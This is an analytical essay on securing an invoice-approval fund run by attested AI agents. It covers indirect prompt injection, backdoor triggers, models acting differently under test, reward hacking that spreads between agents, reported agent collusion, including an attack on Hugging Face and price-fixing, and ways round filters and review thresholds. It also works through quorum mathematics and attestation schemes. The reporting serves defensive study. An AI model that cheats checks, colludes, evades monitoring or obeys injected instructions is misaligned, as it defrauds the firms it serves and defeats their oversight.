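An ordinary program that compares an invoice with a contract treats both as data, so no sentence in the invoice can change how the comparison works. A language model, however, receives its system prompt, the contract and the invoice as one text, and any part of that text can affect what the model does next. Someone who controls part of the text can therefore add their own instructions, which is called prompt injection. The injection is indirect if the instructions arrive in material the agent looks up or receives while it works.

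The measured parts of the agent don't change, so its attestation report remains valid. Forough and colleagues point out that external tools and document stores usually lie outside the protected hardware. They cite EchoLeak, a 2025 attack in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak sensitive data without the user doing anything.

An attacker's most obvious way into the fund is the invoice. An attacker can also hide instructions in the description that tells the agent how to use a tool. Chu also describes documents that corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated task weeks later. Omega's protected memory would not prevent this, because the attested agent writes the false entry itself.

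The success rate of injection attacks varies widely with the model and the defence. *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) reports that 37.8% of attacks in AgentDyn, a benchmark with 60 tasks and 560 injection attempts, succeeded against an agent running GPT-4o without a defence. Newer models do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Sol a score of 97.13% for resisting indirect injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If this means that 2.87% of attempts succeed, and attempts are independent, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 tries. A supplier who sends the fund two invoices a month could make that many in a year.

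Attackers who can adapt their wording have found ways past every leading model they tried. In March 2026, Gray Swan's *Latest News* reported on a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, and each model failed to resist at least one. Faisal notes that Google's newest Gemini models are among the most resistant to injection on Gray Swan's current benchmark. Several other models cheat less, however. The firms would have to check both results because a model that rarely cheats may still be easy to redirect.

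Zhang and Lu's defence, ATrust, uses a small separate model to divide each document into segments and pass on only what the task requires. It reduced the success rate of attacks on the GPT-4o agent from 37.8% to 4.37%. A stricter defence would ignore every instruction that doesn't come from the user, but real documents contain instructions that the agent needs, such as which account to pay on an invoice. CaMeL, an earlier defence that derives its rules mainly from the user's request, completed none of AgentDyn's tasks.

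Filtering by relevance can also fail, because a false statement can be relevant. Suppose the invoice contains the sentence "The firms extended the contract to the north roof on 3 May." This is relevant to the task and isn't an instruction, so a filter like ATrust might well let it through. If it is false, the agent can find out only by checking the contract.

All the agents in the fund read the same invoice, and using different models protects them only partly. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that 15 to 50% of attacks that work on one model also work on others. The firms have to allow for this when they decide how many agents they need.

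### Influence and collusion between attested agents

An agent can also go wrong because of what another agent tells it, even if no attacker controls either one. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents had to produce work that passed an automated check, and they could see a shared record of what their teammates had submitted. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

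The cheating carried over to new problems. When agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat received a different problem and an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had previously seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, while 2% of the rest did.

Securing the message path does not prevent this kind of influence. If A's agent explains that it approved an invoice because small amounts don't need to be checked against the contract, the counter and the relaying rule ensure that B's and C's agents receive exactly that explanation. The firms could withhold each agent's reasons until all the votes are in. They would also have to keep old explanations out of the agents' memories, since Vaid's agents carried what they had seen into the next task.

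Agents collude when they work together against the interests of the people they serve. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic mentions a milder case from a business simulation, in which Claude Fable 5 justified taking part in price-fixing, which it had earlier called unethical.

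Valid credentials don't prevent collusion, because agents can collude using only actions they have permission to take. Chu observes that authorised actions can cause harm in combination even if none is harmful by itself. Suppose the fund requires a surveyor's report for any invoice above €10,000. A's agent is allowed to ask suppliers to correct their invoices, and it asks the roofer to replace one invoice for €24,000 with three for €8,000. B's agent approves all three. Each request and vote is within the rules, but together they avoid the surveyor's report.

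A Byzantine protocol tolerates collusion among up to f faulty agents, but a protocol that treats attested agents as trusted components isn't designed to handle collusion among them. The firms can make collusion harder by letting the models communicate only through votes in a fixed format, and checking the agents' actions while they run may catch some of the remaining collusion.

### Studying, blaming and withdrawing a known model

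Attestation can't prevent these failures, but it makes them easier to deal with afterwards. If B and C know exactly which agent approved the wrong invoice, they can investigate that agent and not just a model with the same name.

Anthropic's work on Mythos 5 shows how much an investigator can learn from the original weights. In one experiment, Anthropic restarted the model near its harmful actions and reminded it to leave alone every system that the task did not name. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The firms could use a similar method on the disputed invoice, removing one sentence at a time to see when the vote changed. This would show whether the agent had followed a hidden instruction or misread the contract.

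This requires a record of what the agent read, and either access to the weights or help from a developer who has them. The firms could check the record against a report like the one Omega returns with each task.

The same procedure might expose a backdoor that no test could have found in advance. Once an attacker has used the secret key, the fund's records contain an invoice with a working trigger. The firms could show that the model approved this invoice and rejected an almost identical one. That would suggest a backdoor but not prove it, since ordinary models also sometimes change their answers over trivial differences in wording.

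Attestation also helps settle who is responsible for a bad vote. Without it, A could blame the model, and the developer could reply that A must have changed the prompt. A matching report makes tampering by A much less likely, though A could still have supplied false information or broken into its own hardware. The firms can then investigate the developer, the auditor who approved the prompt and the supplier who wrote the invoice. Forough and colleagues describe attestation evidence as raw material for audits.

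If the model turns out to be at fault, the firms can delete its hash from the approved list. Every agent that runs it then fails the next check and can no longer vote. Without attestation, a firm could promise to stop using the model but keep running it. If all the agents run the same model, though, the fund can't pay anyone until the firms have approved a replacement. A new version may also share the old one's weakness, as the 30% rate for Anthropic's newer models suggests.

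All of this happens after the money has gone. The prospect of blame may deter a firm, which has a reputation and perhaps a deposit to lose, and it gives the developer a reason to train the next model better. There is much less reason to expect it to deter the model. A supplier who collected the payment under a false name may be impossible to hold accountable.

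## How many agents are needed if attested ones may vote wrongly?

Investigating a bad vote does not bring the money back, so the firms would rather have enough agents to outvote the ones that are wrong. Neither of the usual rules for how many are needed fits an attested agent with a trusted counter. The 3f+1 rule allows for agents that equivocate, which this agent can't do. The 2f+1 rule for crashes assumes that a faulty agent never sends a wrong vote, but this agent can approve an invoice that it should have rejected. He and Yu worked out the numbers for agents like this.

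### Three quantities

Suppose the warehouse has grown and seven firms now share the fund. Let n be the number of agents and q the quorum. He and Yu describe the agents that may let the group down with three quantities:

- f is the number of Byzantine agents, which can do anything, including signing two conflicting votes. A firm that has extracted the signing key from its own hardware would count here.
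- e is the number of other agents that may approve the same bad invoice. These agents follow the voting protocol but judge wrongly.
- u is the number of other agents whose support may be missing when an invoice is good. They might reject it, abstain, answer too late or send something that the program can't use.

One agent can count towards both e and u, because e concerns bad invoices and u concerns good ones. The Byzantine agents count towards neither.

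The limit f covers the worst case, whereas e and u are statistical. If F is the number of non-Byzantine agents that approve a given bad invoice, e is the smallest number for which

Pr[F > e] ≤ δ,

where δ is a risk that the firms have chosen to accept. They define u in the same way with a second risk, ε. Both limits hold together with a probability of at least 1 − δ − ε, so if the firms accept 5% for each, they can count on both at least 90% of the time.

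### What a quorum of approvals proves

Agreement among the agents does not make their decision valid, and He and Yu need only one possible case to prove it. Suppose no agent is Byzantine, but all seven misread the contract in the same way and approve an invoice for work on the building next door. The protocol has worked correctly, but the fund has paid for work the contract doesn't cover.

If a voting rule depends only on who voted, how they voted and whether their signatures are valid, it can't guarantee that the fund pays only invoices the contract covers. The rule has to accept some set of votes, or the fund would never pay anyone. The agents could send that set when the contract covers the invoice, but they could also send it when the contract doesn't and every agent that approved is mistaken. The rule receives the same input in both cases, so it approves payment in both. Requiring unanimity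 or giving some agents more weight doesn't solve this, because it only changes which sets of votes the rule accepts.

He and Yu conclude that a protocol must rely on something besides agreement. It could use a deterministic check, a trusted verifier, independent evidence that the decision is right, or a limit, e, on how many agents falsely approve. An ordinary program could check that the invoice number is new and that the amount matches the contract's price list. The firms need the limit e for whatever still takes judgement.

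### Choosing the quorum

A bad invoice can collect at most f + e approvals. The quorum has to be larger:

q > f + e.

Two quorums must not approve conflicting payments. Any two sets of q agents out of n share at least 2q − n members, and at least one of these must be an agent that can't sign both payments:

2q − n > f.

The false endorsers don't appear in this condition. An agent that misjudges an invoice still signs only one vote per decision.

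Finally, a good invoice must be able to reach the quorum even if the Byzantine agents stay silent and u others are no help:

q ≤ n − f − u.

To find out whether any quorum works, the firms can try the largest one that the last condition allows, q = n − f − u. Substituting it into the other two gives

n > 2f + e + u and n > 3f + 2u.

With e and u at zero, the second of these is the familiar n > 3f.

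Suppose the seven firms allow for one Byzantine agent, three false endorsers and one unusable vote. The quorum must then be more than four, both to stop bad invoices and to prevent conflicting payments, and no more than five to let good invoices through, so it must be five. With a quorum of four, the Byzantine agent and the three false endorsers could approve a bad invoice. If the quorum were six, the Byzantine agent and one agent that wrongly rejected a good invoice could block it.

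If a fourth agent can make the same mistake, no quorum works for seven agents, because it would have to be both more than five and at most five. Adding an eighth agent that doesn't make that mistake would allow a quorum of six.

The firms could avoid estimating e separately by treating every false endorser as fully Byzantine. He and Yu show that 3(f + e) + 1 agents are then enough, or 13 instead of seven in the first case. They call this reduction deliberately pessimistic because it allows for conflicting votes that false endorsers cannot send. The table gives the smallest group that meets the three conditions in several cases.

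| Byzantine agents (f) | False endorsers (e) | Unusable votes (u) | Smallest group | Quorum | Group size if false endorsers count as Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 13 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 16 |

### If no agent can equivocate

Now suppose the counters and the programs around them are sound on every machine, so f = 0. Up to k agents may still vote wrongly in either direction, so e and u both equal k. Both conditions on the size of the group then become n > 2k. Tolerating k bad agents therefore takes 2k+1 agents and a quorum of k+1.

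Tolerating k crashes takes the same number of agents, but a group of this size can't tolerate k crashes on top of k wrong votes, because each crashed agent also counts toward u. If c agents may be down while k others vote wrongly, the group needs 2k+2c+1 members, so the firms need five agents to tolerate one wrong vote and one crash.

This result is consistent with the earlier one that strong agreement takes 3f+1 agents even with counters and signatures, because He and Yu assume that every invoice is either valid or invalid and that every agent outside f, e and u votes accordingly. Strong agreement, by contrast, has to reach a decision even when correct agents want different things, which is why A and B couldn't wait for a slow C when they voted differently in the earlier example. Under He and Yu's assumption, if at most one agent is bad and A and B disagree, one of them must be the bad one.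 C must then be correct and running, so the others can safely wait for its vote.

This reasoning fails for invoices that careful agents could disagree about, such as one for gutters under a contract for "the roof". A and B might disagree even though both are competent, C might really have crashed, and the group could wait forever. The firms would need to set a deadline after which a person decides.

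### Where the estimates come from

To estimate e, the firms run the whole group of agents on invoices known to be bad and count how many agents approve each one. They take a high value from these counts and add a margin because the sample is limited. They do the same with invoices known to be good to estimate u. He and Yu suggest that the estimates should typically expire after 30 days, or immediately if anyone changes a model or tool. Identity attestation can reveal such a change.

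Showing that a risk is small takes many tests. If the firms tried 500 bad invoices and never saw more than three agents approve the same one, they could be 95% confident only that four or more agents would approve fewer than about 0.6% of such invoices. He and Yu point out that a few hundred examples can't support a claim that a risk is one in a million.

The firms also have to test the agents as a group. Suppose three agents each approve half of all bad invoices, and any two of them both approve a quarter. If every bad invoice gets either no approvals or two, none gets all three. If every bad invoice gets either one approval or three, a quarter get all three. Tests of single agents and of pairs would give the same results in both cases.

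The conditions on q also assume that all agents judge the same invoice and the same evidence, that the Byzantine agents are the same ones throughout, and that the test invoices resemble the real ones. A dishonest supplier that knows which models the firms run can undermine the last assumption by looking for the rare kind of invoice that most of them misjudge. An average over ordinary invoices is a poor guide to how the models will judge that kind.

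The most serious weakness is that an estimate from tests fails if a model behaves differently when tested. A model with a hidden trigger would reject every bad invoice in the tests, and the firms would record an e of zero. Once an invoice contained the trigger, the true e would be the number of agents running that model. A misaligned model that could recognise a test might do the same without a trigger. More test invoices wouldn't help, because they would still only measure how the model behaves in tests.

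If an adversary can influence agents, He and Yu suggest either replacing the average with a worst-case limit or counting the affected agents in f. A worst-case limit on e suits a misaligned model behind a sound counter, since the model can time its wrong votes but still can't equivocate. The firms can't measure this limit, so they have to assume one. For instance, they could assume that at most one of the models in use is misaligned, and set e to the largest number of agents that share a model.

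### Deceitful agents in Basilic

He and Yu were not the first to divide up Byzantine faults. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2022), in *Basilic*, present a family of protocols for groups with t Byzantine, d "deceitful" and b "benign" members. A deceitful agent sends conflicting messages to split the group but otherwise follows the protocol. A benign agent may crash or send useless messages but never sends conflicting ones. The group needs

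n > 3t + d + 2b.

Each deceitful agent adds only one to the required group size because its own votes expose it. Agents sign every vote, and the recipients compare the votes they have received. Two conflicting votes with the same agent's signature prove fraud, so the others exclude that agent and carry on. He and Yu mistakenly describe deceitful agents as unable to equivocate, though equivocating is what defines them.

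An attested agent that approves a bad invoice sends the same vote to everyone, so the others have no conflicting vote to prove it faulty. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli don't need a separate class for such agents because they assume that each correct participant can check for itself whether a decision is valid.

A group can therefore meet their quorum conditions and still be unsafe for the fund. With t Byzantine agents, the quorum h must satisfy h > (n + d + t)/2 and h ≤ n − b − t. For seven agents with one Byzantine and one benign, h = 5 meets both conditions. But if four other agents can make the same mistake, they and the Byzantine agent have the five votes needed to pay a bad invoice.

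### Errors as crashes

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's errors as crash faults because they are "incorrect but not adversarial", and concludes that 2f+1 agents are enough. A crashed agent never sends a wrong answer, so these errors are not crash faults. The number still matches the 2k+1 above, because in both cases the correct votes outnumber the wrong ones.

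The difficulty is how they limit the number of wrong votes. Patel and colleagues, who work for the company Lyzr, assume that agents err independently, so if each is wrong 5% of the time, a majority of five is wrong only about 0.12% of the time. They report that adding agents, up to 13, whenever a vote was close reduced errors to 3.4 per million.

They also assume that mistaken agents rarely give the same wrong answer. That may be reasonable when agents extract a figure from a document, since many wrong figures are possible. But a vote to pay or reject has only one wrong answer, so all the mistaken agents give it.

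Patel and colleagues did measure how strongly errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means that all agents err together. The correlation was 0.42 for copies of one model, 0.18 when they made the copies' output more random, and about 0.08 for models from different families. Their own formula for correlated errors is

error rate ≤ (1 − ρ) · P + ρ · p,

where ρ is the correlation, p is the error rate of one agent and P is the error rate of the group if errors are independent. With ρ at 0.08 and p at 5%, the last term alone is 0.4%. The formula therefore allows about 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the reported figure. Patel and colleagues state that a group of 11 could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. At that value the formula gives nearly 5%, which is no better than a single agent.

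### Six faulty agents out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) claims much more. It reports that its method, CP-WBFT, works even when 85.7% of agents (six out of seven) are Byzantine. Counting votes could never achieve this, because six wrong votes outnumber one right one.

The "Byzantine" agents in this experiment were just weaker models. In one version, the honest agent ran GPT-4o mini and the other six ran the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and all seven received the same instructions to be helpful. For each task, Zheng and colleagues chose ten questions that strong models tended to get right and weak ones wrong. Even so, the seven agents' first answers to the maths questions were right 59 to 70% of the time, depending on how the agents were connected, so the "Byzantine" agents must have answered more than half of them correctly.

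In this method, each agent scores its confidence in its answer from 0 to 1 and adopts a neighbour's answer if that answer has a higher score. The group then selects the answer with the highest average score, using the number of supporters only to break ties. The group was right 90 to 100% of the time on the maths questions, but only 20 to 40% of the time on a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game.

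A second version uses a small classifier, trained on right and wrong answers, to compute the confidence score from the model's internal activity while it answers. The honest agent ran Llama 3.1 and the other six ran Llama 3, both with 8 billion parameters. Only the honest agent had the right answer at the start, but the group ended with it every time on both tasks.

The experiment shows that a group can sometimes identify its most competent member, which could help the fund if most agents were honest but poor at reading contracts. It does not test agents that want the wrong outcome. In the first version, a misaligned agent could report a confidence of 1.00. The second version would be harder to manipulate, but Zheng and colleagues trained its classifier on honest mistakes and did not try it on a model that recognises a bad invoice and approves it anyway.

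### Agents with the same weights

These calculations all depend on how many agents are wrong about the same invoice. If the seven firms compare attestation reports and all seven hashes match, they have confirmed that nobody has tampered with an agent, but also that all seven agents have the same flaws.

He and Yu prove a lower limit on the risk in this situation. Suppose some event makes every copy of a model approve the same bad invoice, and there are enough copies to form a quorum. The fund then pays whenever the event occurs, so the probability of a bad payment is at least the probability of the event, however many copies take part.

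Suppose 1% of bad invoices have wording that fools the model, whichever firm runs it. Seven copies of the model, or even seven hundred, will then all approve at least 1% of bad invoices. If seven agents each erred on 1% of bad invoices independently, five or more of them would approve the same invoice for only about two in every billion bad invoices.

Every agent that isn't Byzantine could make the same mistake. Then e equals n − f, and the quorum would have to be larger than f + (n − f), which is n. The group has only n votes, so no quorum is large enough. Adding another copy doesn't help, because it raises both n and e by one.

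Copies of a model don't always fail together, because the firms may use different prompts and random sampling can split the votes on a borderline invoice. He and Yu illustrate the range with invented figures for seven agents, one of them Byzantine. For seven copies of one model, they assume an e of 5 and a u of 2. The quorum would then have to be more than 6 and at most 4, so no quorum works. For a group drawn from three model families, they assume an e of 2 and a u of 1, and a quorum of five works.

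### How alike different models' errors are

Running different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of test results and 71 on another. The questions given to the 71 models had three wrong options each, so two models that guessed at random would choose the same wrong option a third of the time when both were wrong. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of them a version of the other that could also process images, did so 97% of the time.

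Models tended to agree more on their errors when they came from the same developer, had the same architecture, were similar in size or were more accurate. If the firms switched to more accurate models, they could therefore have fewer errors, but the remaining errors could be more alike.

The closest measurement to the fund's task comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of legal knowledge. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it.

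Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. He and Yu recount that engineers had hoped separately written versions of a program would fail on different inputs, until a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson showed that such versions can fail on the same inputs.

### Using hashes to choose a mixed group

The hashes in the attestation reports show firms which of them share a model, so they can require some to switch. If firms merely said which model they ran, several could claim to run different ones while all using the cheapest.

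Jiangshan Yu (2023), in *Fault Independence in Blockchain*, proposes this for blockchains. Remote attestation reveals each replica's hardware, operating system and application software. Yu measures the variety of the group by its entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of replicas with configuration i. Seven agents with one model have an entropy of 0, and seven agents with seven different models have about 2.8. By Yu's calculation, Bitcoin scored below 3 in February 2023 even if each of its large mining pools had a different configuration, because a few pools held most of the computing power. Eight replicas with eight configurations reach 3.

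However, a group that votes by quorum can have higher entropy and still be less safe. If five of the seven agents run one model and the other two each run a different one, the entropy is about 1.15. If four run one model and three run another, it is about 0.99. The first group has higher entropy, but a flaw in its main model gives a bad invoice all five votes needed for a quorum, while no single model in the second group has five votes.

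A cap on the number of agents per hash is more direct. The seven-agent fund with one Byzantine agent and one unusable vote can tolerate three false endorsers, so the firms could allow at most three agents with the same weights. This keeps bad invoices out as long as different models don't make the same mistake, but it doesn't guarantee that good invoices get paid. If three copies all wrongly reject an invoice, u is 3, and the fund would need ten agents. With seven, the payment would wait until people stepped in.

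Copies within the cap still keep the fund running when a machine breaks. As Yu notes about replicas in general, they also limit the power of a malicious operator, who controls only its own copy.

Comparing hashes shows whether two models have identical weights, but not whether their weights are related. Training a model slightly more, compressing it, or adding the ability to process images changes its hash completely. The two Llama models that shared 97% of their errors would have looked unrelated by their hashes. Developers' training records could show where a model came from, but He and Yu note that operators usually can't inspect the history of a closed model. They recommend setting e pessimistically in that case.

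Attacks also carry over between models. Suppose seven firms each run a different model, and an attacker writes a hidden instruction that works on one of them. Zou's figure of 15 to 50% suggests that it would also work on one to three of the other six on average. That would make two to four agents in total, and four is too many for the seven-agent fund.

Adding variety may also force the firms to replace a good model with a worse one, which can by itself increase both e and u. The goal is a small e for the whole group, and the number of different hashes is only a rough guide to it. An earlier design by He and Yu, *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), selects agents partly by how often each pair has failed together in tests. These joint failure rates are a better guide than the hashes, although pairs alone don't determine how often a whole quorum fails.

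### Different models, same evidence

Seven unrelated models will all approve a bad invoice if they all rely on the same false entry in the supplier register. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) therefore proposes counting separate causes of failure instead of agents. Its measure is the smallest number of things that have to go wrong to affect enough agents for a quorum. If approval takes three votes out of five and three of the agents use the same register, the measure is 1.

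They prove that the number of failures needed for a wrong payment to be approved can stay at 1 for a group of any size. Adding agents without raising the quorum can never increase this number, because every set of agents that could approve a payment before can still do so. It rises only if the firms require more approvals or give the agents separate sources. If a payment needs five approvals and no single failure affects more than two agents, at least three failures must happen at once.

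The result depends on which causes the firms have thought of. Two agents might look up a supplier through different online services, which suggests a result of 2 if both agents must approve. If both services copy from one database, the correct result is 1. Discovering such a link can lower the result but never raise it.

Attestation helps with part of this work, because attested tool lists show which agents query the same register, though not where the register gets its data. The firms could then have some agents check an invoice against the contract, others against the surveyor's report and others against the supplier's own records. But if these details are published, an attacker can learn which weakness would affect the most agents, a risk Yu also points out for software configurations. The firms could instead let only their verifier see the full attestation reports and have it confirm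 that the group meets the agreed limits.

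## Can an agent's behaviour be attested?

The size of a group depends partly on e, the number of agents that may approve the same bad invoice. Hashes don't reveal e, because they identify agents without describing what the agents do. Signed proof of how an agent behaves might let the firms assume a smaller e, or even treat the agent as harmless. Researchers have built systems that sign test results, confirmation that a safety filter ran, a record of an agent's actions, or the facts that justify an action.

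### Checking properties instead of hashes

The idea of attesting a program's behaviour is older than AI agents. Haldar, Chandra and Franz objected in *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004) that ordinary attestation "says nothing about program behavior". Patches are a further problem, because a program with ten optional patches can exist in 1,024 versions, each with its own hash.

Haldar and his co-authors proposed running the program inside a trusted virtual machine, software that executes other programs and can observe everything they do. An ordinary hash identifies the virtual machine. The virtual machine checks whether the program has a required property and signs the result, so any version of the program with that property passes.

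They built two examples. In the first, a file-sharing network, the virtual machine checked every outgoing message against two rules: a computer that announced itself had to give its own network address, and a computer that offered a file had to have it. Without these rules, an attacker could direct a flood of traffic at a victim. Exchanging 5,000 messages took about ten seconds with or without the checks. In the second, a project that searches for large prime numbers on volunteers' computers, the server sent each computer test calculations and used the results to decide how far to rely on its answers.

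The message check covers every message, so it finds every violation of the two rules. The test calculations cover only a sample, and the server has to predict the rest. That prediction is reasonable for arithmetic, since a processor handles test calculations and real ones the same way, but a language model might behave differently when it is being tested.

### Test results

Suppose an auditor tests a model on a set of invoices and sends the model's score to the firms. The firms have to trust that the auditor tested the right model and reported the true result. The auditor may also have trouble running the test, because the developer doesn't want to hand over the weights and the auditor doesn't want to hand over the invoices, which the developer could use to train the model.

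Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, solve both problems with a TEE:

1. The TEE starts from published software, creates a key pair and signs a report that contains the public key.
2. The developer uses this key to send the weights in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the test program and the questions.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements.
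4. It signs the score together with hashes of the weights, the test program and the questions, and publishes the result in a public log.
5. When the model later goes into use, another TEE compares its hash with the log. It then signs each reply together with the prompt, the model's hash and the score.

With the last step, firm B could check that the model behind A's vote was the one the auditor had tested.

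The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It was slow because its TEE could not use a graphics processor. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, which is 2.2 times the $2.61 it cost on a similar processor without the TEE and about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of as little as five times with graphics processors that support attestation.

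*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses such a graphics processor and has far less overhead. The system signs hashes of the model, the tokenizer, the test set and the score, along with the graphics processor's report. The main difficulty was that large test sets stay on a disk the operator controls, so Firm A could let the TEE hash a set of difficult invoices and then swap in easy ones before the model read them.

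The system prevents this by hashing each record at the moment the model reads it and multiplying the results:

MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b).

Here M is the collection of records read, h(b) is the hash of record b, treated as a number in a finite field, and M_b is the number of times the model read that record. The program can shuffle the records without changing the final value, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Each hash covers both a record and its position in the set, so returning a different record from the one requested changes the final value.

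Chantasantitam and her co-authors tried this on three models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. A general-knowledge test took 0.93 to 2.46% longer when the test set fitted into protected memory, and 7.69 to 11.24% longer when it stayed on disk. A translation test, in which the model spends much more time on each record, took at most 0.5% longer. They verified the protocol with Tamarin but excluded physical attacks on the hardware, which firm A could attempt on its own server.

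The same system can sign a record of training. Firm A could prove that it trained the approved model further on a particular set of invoices, that the new model got a particular score, and that this model wrote a particular answer. B would still have to judge whether the training invoices were suitable.

A valid certificate proves that one model obtained one score on one test, but not how many times somebody ran the test. If a model passes one time in five, ten attempts will produce at least one pass about 89% of the time, and A could publish a pass and leave out the other results. A log that recorded every test when it began would expose the missing results.

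The tested model may also differ from the one in use. Schnabl's method lets a developer test a compressed copy and deploy the full model, with signed proof that the copy came from the original. But in the prototype's general-knowledge test, the compressed model got 51.4% of questions right and the full one 58.9%, partly because the two runs allowed different lengths of text. The two models may also handle an invoice differently. Every session in that system starts with an empty memory, so the score doesn't cover an agent that has collected months of notes about suppliers.

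### Safety filters

A filter can examine every reply an agent gives, including replies to inputs that no test contained. But the user of a remote agent can't see whether its developer has switched the filter on. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* proposes a method that lets the user check this while keeping the agent private. The developer puts a public filter inside a small program that handles everything the agent receives and sends. The TEE measures this program, including the filter, before loading the developer's private agent. For each reply, the hardware signs the program's hash and a hash of the request and reply.

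The paper simulates three ways of cheating. In ten trials, the developer changed a line of the filter's code. In a hundred, somebody altered a byte of the signed report, and in another hundred, the reply. Verification detected all 210 attempts. Running the agent and filter in a TEE added 34% to the response time on average, and the signature added another tenth of a second. The server was cheap at $0.19 an hour, though it cost 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one.

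These attacks test the proof that the filter ran, not how well it filters. The content filter, Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of the unsafe messages in a public collection, and 59% of the messages it flagged were unsafe. Its F1 score, a kind of average of the two, was 0.56. If a filter for bad invoices performed no better, it would pass 46 of every 100 bad invoices, each with valid proof that the filter had examined it. Agents with the same filter would also tend to miss the same invoices, so running it seven times would add little.

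Llama Guard 3 is an old filter, and newer ones may well do better. But the filter has to be public for others to verify its hash, so a dishonest developer can test harmful replies on a copy until one gets through. The secret agent might also attack the filter from inside the TEE if it can run commands there. The paper recommends limiting the secret part to text such as prompts, and warns against presenting proof that a filter ran as proof of safety.

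In the fund, such a proof would stop firm A from secretly turning the filter off. The firms could then count on the filter's measured error rate, as long as nobody had tailored invoices to get past it.

### Observed actions

In AEGIS, Li and colleagues' system, a verifier checks signed records of an agent's actions against limits for its task, every second by default. A person can write these limits, use a template, or have a language model derive them from the task description. Depending on how serious a violation is, the system slows the agent down, withdraws its access to files, suspends it, or ends its job and cancels its credentials.

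Li's team built four attacks, each of a different kind. One hid instructions in a shared data file, one left them in a shared temporary folder, one used a compromised tool, and one had two agents work together to smuggle out data. On real hardware, AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, typically within half a second. By then, between 50 and 519 bytes had left the machine. At the default setting, the verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time.

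In a separate simulation, the limits alone caught three of the four attacks. Catching the fourth required a list of phrases known from earlier attacks. Removing any one of three other checks also let one attack through, and limits on file locations alone caught none. The simulation included only one attack of each kind, so it provides little evidence about what share of real attacks the limits would catch. None of the 42 harmless actions triggered a false alarm, but that result would not be surprising even if the true false-alarm rate were as high as 7%.

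AEGIS detects violations after they happen. A half-second delay is short enough to interrupt the copying of a large file, but a vote is a single short message, so the verifier would have to check the agent's record before anyone counted the vote. AEGIS also relies on the machine's kernel, which firm A controls unless it runs inside a TEE.

With suitable limits, this kind of monitoring could reveal that A's agent had opened the file containing the signing key, contacted a supplier or read a competitor's prices. It would not reveal a false endorsement, because an agent that wrongly approves an invoice still opens the invoice and the contract and sends a vote, as its task requires.

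A complete record also helps only if somebody examines the right part of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models might have reached the internet during tests. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic found this set, which contained a fourth incident, only while preparing material for METR.

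### Evidence for the payment itself

Instead of watching the agent, the firms could demand proof that the payment is justified. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, takes this approach from human institutions. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for dangerous interactions and a valid licence, and nobody has to inspect the doctor's reasoning. Applied to the fund, the method works like this:

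1. The agent asks a control program for permission to pay invoice 31. The program returns a random request number and a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The agent collects signed statements from independent sources. The contract register confirms the price, a surveyor confirms that the work is finished, and the supplier register confirms the account number. Each statement includes the request number and an expiry time.
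3. The control program checks that all the statements are there, that their signatures are valid, that they belong to this request and that none has expired.
4. It applies a fixed rule to the facts in the statements, and refuses the payment unless the rule allows it.
5. If the rule allows it, the program makes the payment or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It records the evidence and the decision in a log that reveals later changes.

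The agent can't forge the evidence because it doesn't have the sources' keys. It also can't reuse the surveyor's statement for another invoice, because the request number wouldn't match. Each firm could run its own copy of the control program, and all the correct copies would reach the same decision from the same evidence. For this part of the work, following the algorithm is again the same as judging correctly, as in an ordinary replicated service.

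Salfeld-Nebgen has published a working prototype and examples, but no measurements of how it performs under attack. He acknowledges that a signature proves only that the surveyor said the roof was finished, and that the method doesn't stop an agent from splitting a harmful goal into steps that are each permitted. For example, the three €8,000 invoices that replaced one for €24,000 would all pass a rule that requires a surveyor's report only above €10,000.

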